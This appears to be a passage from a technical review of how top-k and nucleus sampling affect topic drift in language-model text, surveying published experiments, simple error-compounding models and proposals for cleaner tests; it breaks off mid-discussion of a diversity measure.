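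Human-written context helped very little. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the continuations from 0 to 5 without knowing which was which. Human-written context improved ratings by about 1% for quality and about 3% for consistency with the context. Neither gap clearly grew as the preceding text went from 20 to 60 tokens. The main test used full sampling, and a repeat with k=40 gave similar results.

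He and colleagues also gave the model 120 tokens of shuffled words from an article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer. The model continued with sensible text about a wing commander replacing Headlam in October 1942. In a larger test, the effect of shuffled context shrank as the model wrote more text after it. They call this self-recovery.

In these examples, the model mostly recovered the ability to write sentences. The shuffled article still contained Headlam's name and the vocabulary of squadrons, so its subject survived the shuffling. When the article was replaced with random words ending in "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person", the model wrote grammatical text about the death of a party official in "New Canterbury City", taking its subject from whatever words were there. This is one printed sample, but it fits the first kind of damage described above, in which an odd word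 can set a new topic for otherwise well-formed text.

The consistency ratings can't settle the question either. The raters judged whether the last 20 tokens fitted the whole context, including up to 60 tokens that the model had written. If the model had already changed the subject in those tokens, a continuation on the new subject would have looked consistent. He et al. also tested contexts of only up to about 100 tokens, whereas the rise in uncertainty appears over several hundred. They acknowledge that their measures are only proxies, and that a model that ignored its context would pass.

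A small extension of the compounding model makes room for recovery. Suppose a text that is on course slips with probability $e$ at each step, and one that has slipped gets back on course with probability $r$. The share of texts off course, $x$, then changes as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t(1-r) + (1-x_t)\,e$$

and settles at $e/(e+r)$. With $r=0$ this is the original formula, and every text goes wrong in the end. With $r=0.1$, which means a slip lasts ten steps on average, the share off course on peaked steps settles at about 9% for k=40 and 20% for k=640, and it gets there within a few dozen steps. With $r=0.01$ the shares are 51% and 72%.

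The measurements fit a recovery rate that depends on k. At moderate k, Basu and colleagues' curves level off, as they should if the model recovers as often as it slips. At large k they climb for 900 tokens, so recovery must be slow or incomplete. Nobody has measured $r$ for topic, and it could be much lower than for grammar. A model can repair a broken sentence from its general knowledge of English, but to return to the original subject it has to give the prompt more weight than the more recent text.

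In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), researchers inserted identical errors at different points in chains of reasoning, and the late ones harmed the final answer significantly more than the early ones. This may be because early errors left more time for correction. However, a maths problem has a right answer for the model to come back to, while a story that has moved from a lighthouse to a wedding may have nothing to lead the model back.

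Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the formula $(1-e)^n$ on different grounds. They argue that errors are neither uniform nor independent. Only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they call these key tokens, with transitions between topics among their examples. The rest follow from grammar and the nearby words, and the model gets them right more and more reliably as context builds up. With $m$ key tokens in a text of $n$, they propose

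$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^m\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-m}$$

If $m$ grows more slowly than $n$, reliability falls much more slowly than the simple formula implies, and if $m$ stops growing, reliability stops falling. They point out that current models stay coherent over many pages, which a uniform 1% error rate would make almost impossible.

The objection to the uniform rate is sound, but the claim that $m$ grows slowly is weaker. Arbuzov and colleagues' main measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens, and a fixed percentage means $m$ grows in proportion to $n$. Reliability then still decays exponentially, but with a smaller exponent. They describe the formula as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. An open-ended story also keeps reaching points where it could change subject, so the number of key decisions seems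 less likely to be limited in a story than in a proof.

Their account of what happens after a key error closely resembles drift. Most slips, such as a clumsy synonym, have no lasting effect. But an error on a key token moves the model into a different region of meaning, and the words that follow agree with the wrong choice, so the text remains fluent. If that is right, counting unsuitable tokens overstates the risk of drift, because only a few of them can change the topic.

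### Drift without a bad word

A text can also change its subject without any unsuitable token. At many points several subjects are plausible, and the sampler picks one at random. The new sentence makes other subjects plausible, and the sampler picks again. After a few such changes the text may be far from the prompt's subject, even though any two neighbouring sentences would seem to fit together. The passage that went from a bicycle wheel to the wheel on India's flag and then to Indian independence is an example.

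Basu and colleagues' Shannon text that ended in Afghanistan looks like another. It goes from deciphering messages to the National Security Agency, from the agency to the Soviet Union, then to Russian spies, the CIA, a disinformation campaign and the Bush family. The sentences are clumsy, but most of the links are ordinary associations. By contrast, the text they generated at a target of 6 bits opens with the CIA training cryptanalysts and in its second sentence has Belgium introducing "Bermuda rugby". That jump needs at least one very unlikely word. (Both texts come from an adaptive method that adjusts k to hold surprise near a target, so neither is an example of a fixed k.)

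A larger k makes wandering worse only if words that continue the subject tend to outrank words that leave it. Suppose that 100 of the 500 suitable tokens at the flat step would open a new subject. If those 100 are spread evenly through the ranking, the chance of a new subject is 20% at both k=40 and k=640. If they all rank in the bottom half, the chance is zero at k=40 and 20% at k=640, and over ten such steps at k=640 the chance of at least one new subject is 89%. Words that continue the subject probably do rank higher, since a model trained on real documents has learned that most sentences stay on the subject of the last one. But at the ambiguous points described earlier, even a small k lets in words that change the subject.

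If bad tokens cause the drift, a better cutoff should prevent most of it. If the text drifts through a series of good tokens, a cutoff can reduce the drift only by removing legitimate choices, which makes the text blander. Keeping the text on topic would then require something beyond the choice of each token, such as a plan.

### When two values of k part ways

Khanbayov and Kurban extend their single-step comparison of two values of k to a whole text. The two settings share their draws as before, so the texts stay identical as long as every token is in the top 40. When a draw first lands on a token ranked 41 to 640, that token stays in the k=640 text but is redrawn for the k=40 text, and the two texts diverge from then on.

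Their theorem multiplies the chances of agreement at each step, $Z_{40}/Z_{640}$, and averages over the shared texts because these ratios depend on what the model has written so far:

$$P(\text{parted within } T \text{ steps}) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Z_{40,t}}{Z_{640,t}}\right]$$

On the peaked step, the retained masses are 0.970 and 0.985, a ratio of 0.985. The probability that the two texts stay together over 100 such steps is $0.985^{100}$, or about 22%, so about 78% of pairs diverge. About half of all pairs have diverged by step 45. A single flat step separates 92% of pairs, more than 100 peaked steps do.

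Because at every step k=40 allows only a subset of the tokens that k=640 allows, no way of pairing the two settings would make fewer than 78% of pairs diverge. This figure also means that if a judge labels each text as drifting or not, the share that drifts at k=640 can't differ from the share at k=40 by more than 78 percentage points over those 100 steps. The compounding model is well within this limit, since its chances of at least one unsuitable token are 92% at k=640 and 64% at k=40, a difference of 28 points.

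Two texts part when they differ by at least one word, which can happen without either drifting off topic. After parting at a flat step, both may go on to discuss the same subject in different terms. Khanbayov and Kurban show such a pair from Qwen3-1.7B, a small 2025 model, which was solving a grade-school maths problem under two other cutoff rules. The texts part at the ninth token and set out the problem differently, but both reach the right answer of 160. A high parting rate therefore shows that k could have affected the result. Whether it did has to be measured separately, and the differences in accuracy that Khanbayov and Kurban found on current models were small.

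### Telling the two routes apart

Paired texts could also show how a text drifted, because they identify the exact word at which the larger k made a difference. An experimenter could sort the pairs by whether they diverge at a peaked or a flat step. If bad tokens cause the drift, the k=640 text should leave the subject more often than its partner mainly in pairs that diverge at a peaked step. If wandering causes it, the excess should appear in pairs that diverge at a flat step, where the new word was suitable.

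The surprise of each token gives a second clue. A bad token on a peaked step should show up as a spike just before the subject changes, and if the context then makes the model's predictions less certain, surprise should stay high afterwards. A text that wanders should have no unusual spike, and the model should predict the new subject as confidently as the old one. Basu and colleagues plotted surprise token by token for five texts, which is the kind of record this test needs, but they used it to find repetition and incoherence and did not mark changes of subject.

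A stricter test would be to replace the suspect word with the model's most probable token and generate the rest many times with the same k. If that word caused the drift, drift should become much rarer. If the text was wandering instead, the new texts should drift about as often as before, because they will reach other points where several subjects are possible.

Finally, one could apply a tight cutoff only where the distribution is peaked in one set of texts, and only where it is flat in another. Li and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on maths problems and found that removing the randomness from the flattest steps helped very little. The result could easily be the opposite for drift because, unlike most maths solutions, a story nearly always has several good subjects to choose from.

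## What do experiments that vary k show?

The direct evidence on k and drift comes mostly from two studies from 2019 and one from 2021, all on versions of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion parameters. All three found that text gets more varied as k grows, and one found that it also gets less like its prompt. None of them measured whether the text had left its subject, so what they show about drift depends on how well variety and similarity to the prompt indicate it.

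### Stories at every k from 1 to the whole vocabulary

In 2019, See and colleagues ran the widest sweep of k, using two models to write stories from the Reddit premises that Fan and colleagues had collected. One was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which See and colleagues trained further on Reddit stories after its initial training on 40 gigabytes of web text. The other was the Fusion Model, which Fan and colleagues had designed to keep a story close to its premise and had trained only on the Reddit stories. At each value of k, each model wrote 1,000 stories of exactly 150 words, each from a different premise.

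For both models, prompt similarity fell as k rose. GPT-2's stories were closer to their prompts than the Fusion Model's at every k, although only the Fusion Model was designed specifically to follow the prompt.

See and colleagues also counted how many of a story's words, word pairs and word triples appear in its premise. GPT-2 again copied more than the Fusion Model at every k, and below about k=100 it generally copied much more than people do. In that range, less overlap with the premise brings the text closer to human writing, so a decline would be a sign of drift only once overlap fell below the human level.

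A story should mention most of the people and places named in its premise, but both models generally mentioned fewer of them than human writers did at any k smaller than the whole vocabulary. So at small k, GPT-2 was repeating the premise's ordinary words while leaving out many of its names.

One premise is that the Queen of England lives longer every time someone says "long live the queen". At k=10, GPT-2 wrote about a queen who cannot die, which is clumsy but on topic. At k=1000, it kept the Queen but dropped the premise, and wrote about her trying to get a look at an abandoned plane. The Fusion Model was off topic at both settings. Its k=10 story has no queen and is about a frightened narrator waiting for a visit from a father. The human story follows the premise better than any of the machine stories. Its narrator is a dying Prince of Wales whose mother seems ageless. However, it would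 score low on a count of shared words, because the printed opening never uses "queen", "England" or "secret".

Most surface statistics approached human levels only at large k. GPT-2's stories matched human ones for variety of word triples at k=600, word pairs at k=800 and single words at k=2,000. Their sentence patterns, measured as sequences of parts of speech, stayed more monotonous than those in human stories until k reached 6,000 to 9,000. Rare words reached the human rate only when k was near the full vocabulary size. At k=2, GPT-2's narrator said twice that he had always been a strong man.

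When See and colleagues read the stories, they found that high-k text clearly lacks common sense, knowledge of the world and coherence across sentences, even though these numbers alone would put the best k somewhere in the thousands. In their example, from GPT-2 at k=1000, the premise is a world without sleep in which someone falls asleep and has the first dream in history. The story mentions a bed, a sleeping creature, a mattress and a "rotting dream", but in between, the narrator hires a dog to help drive a car through the lawn. A measure that compares word vectors could easily rate this story as on topic because it uses much of the premise's vocabulary.

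See and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they say that their study captures diversity better than quality. Their generated stories are also limited to 150 words, while human stories in the collection average 735. The rise in uncertainty that Cao and colleagues and Basu and colleagues measured took several hundred tokens, so drift that builds up slowly would mostly come after the 150-word limit.

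### What prompt similarity rewards

Prompt similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when a story repeats its prompt word for word, so the highest score doesn't indicate the best story. For example, a ten-sentence story made of five copies of a one-sentence prompt and five sentences with a similarity of 0.1 averages 0.55. A good story of the same length in which every sentence has a similarity of 0.3 averages only 0.3.

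The average also doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. A story that drifts, with five sentences at 0.4 followed by five at 0, averages 0.2, the same as a story that keeps a loose link to the prompt throughout, with ten sentences at 0.2 each.

Rare words also make the similarity scores harder to interpret. The sentence vectors that See and colleagues used give common words little weight, so a few unusual words can change a vector a lot. A larger k brings in more unusual words, so similarity would probably fall somewhat even if every story stayed on topic.

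Repetition can badly distort a drift score, as *Projected Autoregression* shows. The scores mentioned earlier, which compare the words at the start of a text with those at the end, were high for every method except greedy decoding. Greedy decoding scored 0.454, but only because its text looped and kept using the same words. With a repetition penalty, it scored 0.966, worse than nucleus sampling at 0.906. Greedy decoding draws nothing at random with or without the penalty, so sampling can't explain the increase, most of which probably comes from the loss of the loops.

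See and colleagues used a more robust test of relevance, but only on human stories. They gave a model a story and ten premises, and checked whether the model assigned the story the highest probability under the correct premise. GPT-2 succeeded 80% of the time and the Fusion Model 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. One could score generated stories similarly, by checking which of ten premises each one fits best. Bland stories generated with a small k would fit all ten about equally well and score near 10%. Stories that copied their premise would still pass, so the test would have to exclude copied phrases.

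### Endings for five-sentence stories

In *Sentence Semantic Regression for Text Generation*, Wang, Li and Zheng (2021) conclude that drift becomes more serious as k grows. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on 88,000 stories from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then had it write the fifth sentence from the first four, using different values of k on the same openings. As k rose, BLEU against the original ending dropped sharply and distinct-n increased a lot. Their own method, which plans a whole sentence before wording it, lost only a little BLEU.

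The trouble is that BLEU against a single ending would fall with k even if the model were perfect. Suppose the model's probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ are exactly those with which people choose the next word. The chance that a word drawn with top-k sampling matches the word in the original ending is

$$m_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2}{Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the retained mass. This is a weighted average of the probabilities of the tokens kept. Each token that a larger k adds is no more probable than those already there, so the average can only fall or stay level. For the four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the chance of a match goes from 44% at k=1 to 39%, 35% and finally 33% at k=4. None of the four words is off topic.

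BLEU also counts longer runs of words, where the effect compounds. If four steps in a row had these probabilities, the chance of matching all four words would fall from 3.7% at k=1 to 1.2% at k=4.

An ending that drifts off topic can even get a higher BLEU score than one that doesn't. In one opening that Wang and colleagues print, Willie has too much stuff, buys a shed, struggles to put it up and calls some friends for help. Suppose the original ending were "His friends helped him finish the shed" (an invented example). GPT-2's ending, "The shed became a nice storage place", shares two of its seven words with that ending, while "His friends took the dog to Spain" shares three of seven.

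The scores were also very low to begin with. In the main experiment, at k=20, GPT-2's BLEU was 0.118 for single words and 0.0015 for runs of up to four. Two people finishing the same story would presumably share few four-word runs either. Wang and colleagues don't report how two human endings compare, so it's unclear how much of the fall in BLEU is ordinary variety.

Distinct-n is less relevant to drift than BLEU is. GPT-2's distinct-1 at k=20 was 0.138, and no sentence of normal length repeats itself that much, so the figure must be for all the endings pooled together. Pooled distinct-n measures how much the endings vary from story to story, and a model that finishes thousands of stories on thousands of subjects should use many different words even if it stays on topic.

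Wang and colleagues offer four of GPT-2's endings to the Willie story as examples of topic drift, but all four mention the shed. The one about a nice storage place is a good ending. In another, the friends buy the shed, which badly contradicts the second sentence, where Willie had already bought it, but the story is still about the shed. In a third, Willie sells the shed and pays for a house with the money, which is perhaps the closest to a change of subject.

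People judged the endings for logic, grammar and informativeness, but only to compare the paper's method with GPT-2. Nobody rated endings at different values of k. In the sweep, GPT-2's endings became more varied and less like the originals as k grew. Drift may have been part of the reason, but we can't determine from these numbers how much it contributed.

### Perplexity and HUSE at k=40 and k=640

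Also in 2019, Holtzman and colleagues compared fewer values of k on a larger GPT-2 with 762 million parameters. They gave the model openings of at most 40 tokens from web documents held back from training and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method.

| | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
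| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Top-k, k=40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k=40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k=640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

A passage counts as ending in a loop if its last phrase occurs at least three times in a row. In every column, k=640 is closer to human text than k=40 is. Holtzman and colleagues add that top-k sampling can match human perplexity if k is high enough, but that the text then has problems with coherence. They base this on reading samples and on how much the probability of the text varies at high k.

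HUSE rises from 0.19 at k=40 to 0.94 at k=640. A score of 1 would mean that the classifier does no better than guessing at whether a passage is human or model text. The classifier sees the model's probabilities as well as the typicality ratings. The perplexity of a k=40 passage is about half that of human text, so the classifier can identify it as unusually predictable even if readers see nothing wrong with it. At k=640 the predictability is close to that of human text, so the classifier mostly loses this clue.

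Average predictability doesn't fully explain the scores. On a logarithmic scale, full sampling is about as far above human text (0.61) as k=40 is below it (0.59), yet full sampling scores 0.67 and k=40 only 0.19. This is probably because nearly all passages at k=40 are predictable, while passages from full sampling vary so much that many look like human ones.

The passages behind the HUSE scores were not pure top-k text either, because Holtzman and colleagues mixed the full distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. The mixing was needed because human writers often use tokens outside the top k, to which top-k sampling gives zero probability. If one token in twenty fell outside the top 40, a 200-token human passage would have about a 0.004% chance of containing no such token. The classifier could then spot human text by its zero probability, and scores did come out near 0 when the team first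 computed them without this mixing, even though people favoured the truncated methods. With the mixing, about 20 tokens in a 200-token passage came from full sampling, so the k=40 passages that people rated could contain tail words that ordinary top-k sampling at k=40 would never produce.

The HUSE result is thus mainly evidence that k=40 makes text too uniform. A reader might well give a low typicality rating to a passage that changes subject, but the published score combines those ratings with probability, so a low score can come from either. The ratings alone would be more useful for measuring drift, although typicality covers more than topic.

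Holtzman and colleagues print a sample that clearly shows a sudden change of subject. The opening sentence is about young whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia. Plain top-k sampling continues with a pumping station that shut down because of construction damage, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as veering off into an unrelated event. The text then gives a web address about killer whales and starts a list of killer whale catastrophes, so it returns to whales but not to the strandings. With k=40 and a temperature of 0.7, the continuation stays with a whale but soon repeats itself. One passage per method can't show how often text drifts, but these two show why less drift alone isn't enough to recommend a small k.

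### Newer work on k

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied k and directly measured how well the text stayed on topic. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study that varied k on more recent models. It tested seven models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Falcon 2 (11 billion). Each model continued the openings of news articles, Wikipedia articles and books for 256 tokens, with k set to 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50.

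In these experiments, a score called coherence fell steadily as k increased. Coherence here is the average log-probability that another model, OPT, gives to the continuation's tokens when they follow the prompt. It is therefore perplexity on a different scale, not a measure of similarity to the prompt.

| | "Coherence" (average log-probability) | The same as a perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| k=1 | −0.76 | 2.1 |
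| k=10 | −1.90 | 6.7 |
| k=50 | −2.23 | 9.3 |
| Human text | −2.74 | 15.5 |

Human text scores lower on this coherence measure than top-k samples at every k tested. Raising k to 50, the largest value tested, moved the score toward the human level, and Garces Arias and colleagues recommend that setting. A drop in this score is therefore not evidence of drift unless it falls below the human level, and it may not be evidence even then.

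They also had five native English speakers rate continuations, but only 39 of them, from three prompts. The instructions said that a coherent text stays on topic and avoids unnatural drift. But the raters gave each text a single score for overall quality, so we can't tell from the scores how much they noticed or minded drift.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters. In one experiment, they counted the tokens each sampler admits at a typical step and had a language model grade the text in stretches of about 1,500 tokens. Among 133 combinations of sampler setting and temperature, those that admitted more tokens tended to get lower grades, with a rank correlation of −0.77 (−1 would mean that grades always fell as the number of admitted tokens rose).

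Temperature complicates this apparently strong evidence that a larger k does harm. For most samplers, a higher temperature both admits more tokens and makes the unlikely ones more probable. Top-k sampling separates the two effects, since k=50 admits about 50 tokens at any temperature. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens, the opening of the top-k text scored around 5 out of 10 at temperature 1, 3.2 at temperature 1.5, and 2 or less at temperature 2. The number of candidates was the same each time, so it can't explain the drop.

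At temperature 1, the opening stretches of texts written by top-k sampling with about 50 candidates got roughly the same grade as those written by rules that typically kept one or two candidates. The grades cover quality and coherence, and a well-written stretch on a new subject could score well. Still, grading a text stretch by stretch is clearly better than averaging over a whole story, because it shows where a text goes wrong.

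*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varies temperature and nucleus sampling's p on the OLMo family of models and measures how similar each model's stories are to one another. Like self-BLEU, this is a measure of variety. Changing p had no consistent effect on it.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would vary only k. One model would continue the same prompts at temperature 1 with, say, k=1, 10, 40, 100, 640 and the whole vocabulary. The texts should run to about 1,000 tokens, since both the rise in uncertainty and any gradual drift take several hundred tokens to appear. Some prompts should have a clear subject, such as instructions for fixing a flat tire, so that a reader can say with confidence when the text has gone off topic.

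Readers who don't know the value of k would then judge whether each paragraph is still on the subject of the prompt and whether it follows from the paragraph before. A paragraph that does neither suggests a sudden break, perhaps after a bad token. If every paragraph follows from the last but the later ones no longer fit the prompt, the text has drifted gradually. Repetition, contradiction and grammar need separate scores, because a text that loops at k=1 could otherwise score well just for staying on topic.

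An experiment needs about 290 texts at each k to tell a drift rate of 20% from one of 30%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. Six values of k would take more than 1,700 texts, or about 1.7 million tokens, which is a lot for people to read. Sharing the random draws between settings, as Khanbayov and Kurban do, would probably reduce the number of texts needed. A language model could do most of the grading if the experimenters first checked it against human readers and against texts with known drift, such as the human-written passages that Liu and colleagues damaged on purpose.

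Graders should also score human continuations of the same prompts, without knowing who or what wrote each text. People change the subject too, so drift at a given k can be attributed to the sampler only if it exceeds the human rate.

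## Does a cutoff that adapts to each step drift less than a fixed k?

Nucleus sampling is the best-known cutoff that adapts to each step, and the evidence doesn't show that it drifts less than a small fixed k. At its usual settings, its text resembles the prompt slightly less than text generated with k=50. But those settings also let in more candidates, and when researchers tune both methods to produce equally varied text, raters judge the results about equally good. Several newer cutoffs reportedly do better than either, but nobody seems to have tested whether they keep text on topic.

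### How nucleus sampling sets its cutoff

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling in 2019 as a replacement for a fixed k. The user picks a probability p, usually 0.9 or higher, instead of a number of tokens. At every step the decoder then does the following:

1. It sorts the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token.
2. It adds up the probabilities from the top and stops as soon as the total reaches p.
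3. It discards every token below that point.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total and draws one token.

The surviving tokens are the nucleus, the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ for which

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x) \ge p$$

The nucleus usually holds between one and a thousand candidates. Its total probability is never below p, so at p=0.95 rescaling raises a token's probability by at most about 5%. Rescaling with k=40 raised it nearly fourteenfold on the flat step worked through earlier.

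On the peaked step, p=0.95 keeps exactly the three suitable tokens. On the flat step, the 500 suitable tokens add up to only 0.90, so the decoder must include unsuitable tokens to make up the remaining 0.05. Each of these has a probability of 0.00002, so it includes 2,500 of them. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token is then 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%.

| | Peaked step: tokens kept | Chance of an unsuitable token | Flat step: tokens kept | Chance of an unsuitable token |
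|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=40 | 40 | 1.0% | 40 | 0 |
| k=640 | 640 | 2.5% | 640 | 0.3% |
| p=0.95 | 3 | 0 | 3,000 | 5.3% |
| p=0.9 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The last row looks ideal only because the suitable tokens on the flat step happen to add up to exactly 0.90. If they held 0.85, p=0.9 would produce an unsuitable token 5.6% of the time. In general, if the suitable tokens rank first and hold a total probability of $G$, then whenever p is greater than $G$ the chance of an unsuitable token is about

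$$1 - \frac{G}{p}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the number of suitable tokens. Top-k sampling goes wrong when there are fewer than k suitable tokens, whereas nucleus sampling goes wrong when the model gives too much probability to unsuitable ones, however many suitable ones there are.

Which rule picks more unsuitable tokens over a whole text therefore depends on the mix of peaked and flat steps. With the numbers above, p=0.95 produces more unsuitable tokens than k=40 once more than about one step in six is flat. DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, counted the candidates at each step while GPT-2 wrote stories from 100 Reddit prompts. Even at a high p, the nucleus often shrank to a single token. Peaked steps are evidently common in stories, which favours nucleus sampling, though the counts don't show how many candidates were unsuitable.

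However, a slip on a flat step probably affects the topic more than a slip on a peaked step, which more often spoils a set phrase. Holtzman and colleagues give nouns and verbs in generic contexts as examples of flat steps, and a strange noun can become the new subject of a text. Nucleus sampling also allows more drift through plausible words. In the earlier variant of the flat step where the 100 tokens that open a new subject all rank low, k=40 never draws one of them, while p=0.95 draws one 19% of the time.

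So we would expect nucleus text to change topic suddenly less often than text written with k=40, and to drift gradually more often. Holtzman and colleagues' samples about stranded whales fit this, though they come from only one prompt. Plain top-k sampling jumped to a pumping station. Nucleus sampling moved from whale calves caught in nets to the feeding grounds of pilot whales, and then to petrels and "a few new fowl".

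### The HUSE result

The best-known evidence for nucleus sampling is its HUSE score of 0.97 at p=0.95, the highest that Holtzman and colleagues measured. Top-k sampling with k=640 scored 0.94. The nucleus text also had a perplexity of 13.1, a little closer to that of human text than the top-k text was.

HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that separates human from machine text, so these scores mean the classifier was wrong on 48.5% and 47% of texts. With 200 generated texts per method, that gap could easily be due to chance. The lead over k=40 is much larger, but for the reasons given earlier it is poor evidence about drift. The published table has no value of k between 40 and 640, where a fixed cutoff might have done as well as nucleus sampling or better.

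### Similarity to the prompt

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Contrastive Decoding*, where they ran both rules as baselines for a new decoding method. They gave two models the first 32 words of a news article, a Wikipedia article or a book, and had each model write 256 more tokens. They used sentence vectors to measure how similar each continuation was to its prompt. Their diversity score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word runs within a continuation, so it falls when a text repeats itself.

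| Model and kind of text | Prompt similarity, k=50 | Prompt similarity, p=0.95 | Diversity, k=50 | Diversity, p=0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, news | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OPT-13B, news | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| OPT-13B, stories | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

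In all six settings, the text written with k=50 was closer to its prompt and less diverse than the text written with p=0.95. Greedy decoding, which looped almost all the time, scored between 0.49 and 0.65 on similarity to the prompt, about the same as k=50. The scores for p=0.95 were 0.03 to 0.08 lower than those for greedy decoding.

Repetition explains part of the gap. The largest difference in similarity, 0.09, is for OPT-13B on Wikipedia, where the k=50 text also repeated itself far more. In the other five settings, diversity differs by at most 0.05 but similarity still differs by 0.02 to 0.05, so repetition is probably not the only cause. The effect of rare words on sentence vectors, mentioned earlier, could explain some of the remaining difference.

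One printed nucleus sample went off topic. It starts with a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game, turns into an email with sender and subject lines, and ends by addressing someone as a great singer. Li, Holtzman and colleagues attribute the change of format to noisy web pages in the training data.

They also hired crowd workers to judge which of two continuations stayed on topic and avoided unnatural drift. But the workers compared the new method only with nucleus sampling and locally typical sampling (described below), not with top-k.

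### What writers and readers preferred

Storium is a website where people take turns writing stories together. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) let its users request a suggested next passage from a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on the site's stories. The writers edited the suggestion, published it and rated the original from 1 to 5. Over three months in 2020, the researchers collected about 200 ratings each for k=40 and p=0.9.

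| | k=40 | p=0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (fits the story so far) | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| Coherence (sentences follow logically) | 3.41 | 2.96 |
| Fluency | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Likability | 3.32 | 3.21 |
| Share of the suggestion that writers kept | 15.6% | 9.9% |

The writers preferred k=40 on every scale, but by very different margins. Relevance, the scale closest to topic, had a gap of only 0.08. If individual ratings vary by about a point, two averages of 200 ratings will differ by roughly 0.1 through chance alone, so that gap is no evidence of a difference. The coherence gap of 0.45 is more than four times the difference expected from chance. The writers seem to have found that the sentences written with k=40 followed from one another better, but not clearly that they fitted the story better.

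Two features of the set-up limit how far this applies to drift. The decoder used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text and so would tend to hide the main weakness of a small k. Akoury and colleagues also cut every suggestion to four sentences, because longer ones had often turned into unrelated and incoherent sentences in their first trials. This removed much of the text in which drift could have appeared. Even so, nine of the ten writers they interviewed named relevance as what most needed improvement.

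DeLucia and colleagues asked a similar question about nucleus sampling alone. They also used the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, trained further on the Reddit stories that Fan and colleagues had collected. Crowd workers rated 100 stories at each of seven values of p on four-point scales, with instructions that included staying on topic as part of coherence. Coherence was highest at p=0.7, significantly lower at 0.9, about the same at 0.95 as at 0.9, and lower again under full sampling. So raising p past a moderate value, like raising k, makes a story less coherent.

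Relevance to the prompt hardly changed, with no significant difference between neighbouring values of p from 0.5 up. Perhaps most raters were satisfied if the prompt influenced the opening sentences. The raters also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.10 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a modest effect on relevance could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers read stories from both rules themselves, with k=40 for top-k, but didn't have crowd workers compare the two. The nucleus stories were vivid and fun to read, but they often left the topic, either by cramming in too many subjects or by switching suddenly. The k=40 stories varied widely. Some stayed on topic for several paragraphs but were boring, some read like a stream of consciousness, and some made no sense. Overall, the researchers preferred the nucleus stories.

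Their printed example contradicts that impression. The prompt describes an office where the staff fight to the death at noon, as in the film *The Purge*. The nucleus story, at p=0.9, has chimes, a darkened room with a desk, and a television showing "The Purge" live. The k=40 story has two people drinking coffee on a train and a man in white with a clipboard, and mentions the Purge only in passing. One pair of stories can't overturn an impression formed from many, but it shows how much the verdict depends on which stories one reads.

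### Comparing the rules at equal diversity

All of these comparisons test one value of k against one value of p. Tightening any cutoff tends to make text more coherent and less varied, so a strict k will beat a loose p on coherence even if the two rules are equally good. A fairer method is to try many settings of each rule and compare quality between settings that produce equally varied text.

In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) compared top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling using the smallest GPT-2, trained further on news text. The model completed sentences from their first ten tokens. Crowd workers rated from 0 to 5 how likely each sentence was to appear in a news article, and the researchers measured variety from the range of word sequences across 50,000 samples. The three methods performed about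 equally. Combining top-k with temperature didn't help, since k=500 at a temperature of 0.8 gave almost the same result as k=30 alone.

They also tested a version of top-k that picks a random k at every step, from 1 up to a maximum, without looking at the distribution. It performed as well as the established rules, including nucleus sampling, which follows the shape of the distribution, so adapting to each step brought no measurable gain on these sentences. However, the sentences were only 40 to 50 tokens long, and a change of subject would rarely lower a rating of how newslike a sentence is.

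Zhang and colleagues made a larger comparison on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, define diversity as the entropy of the texts a rule produces,

$$H = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x)\right]$$

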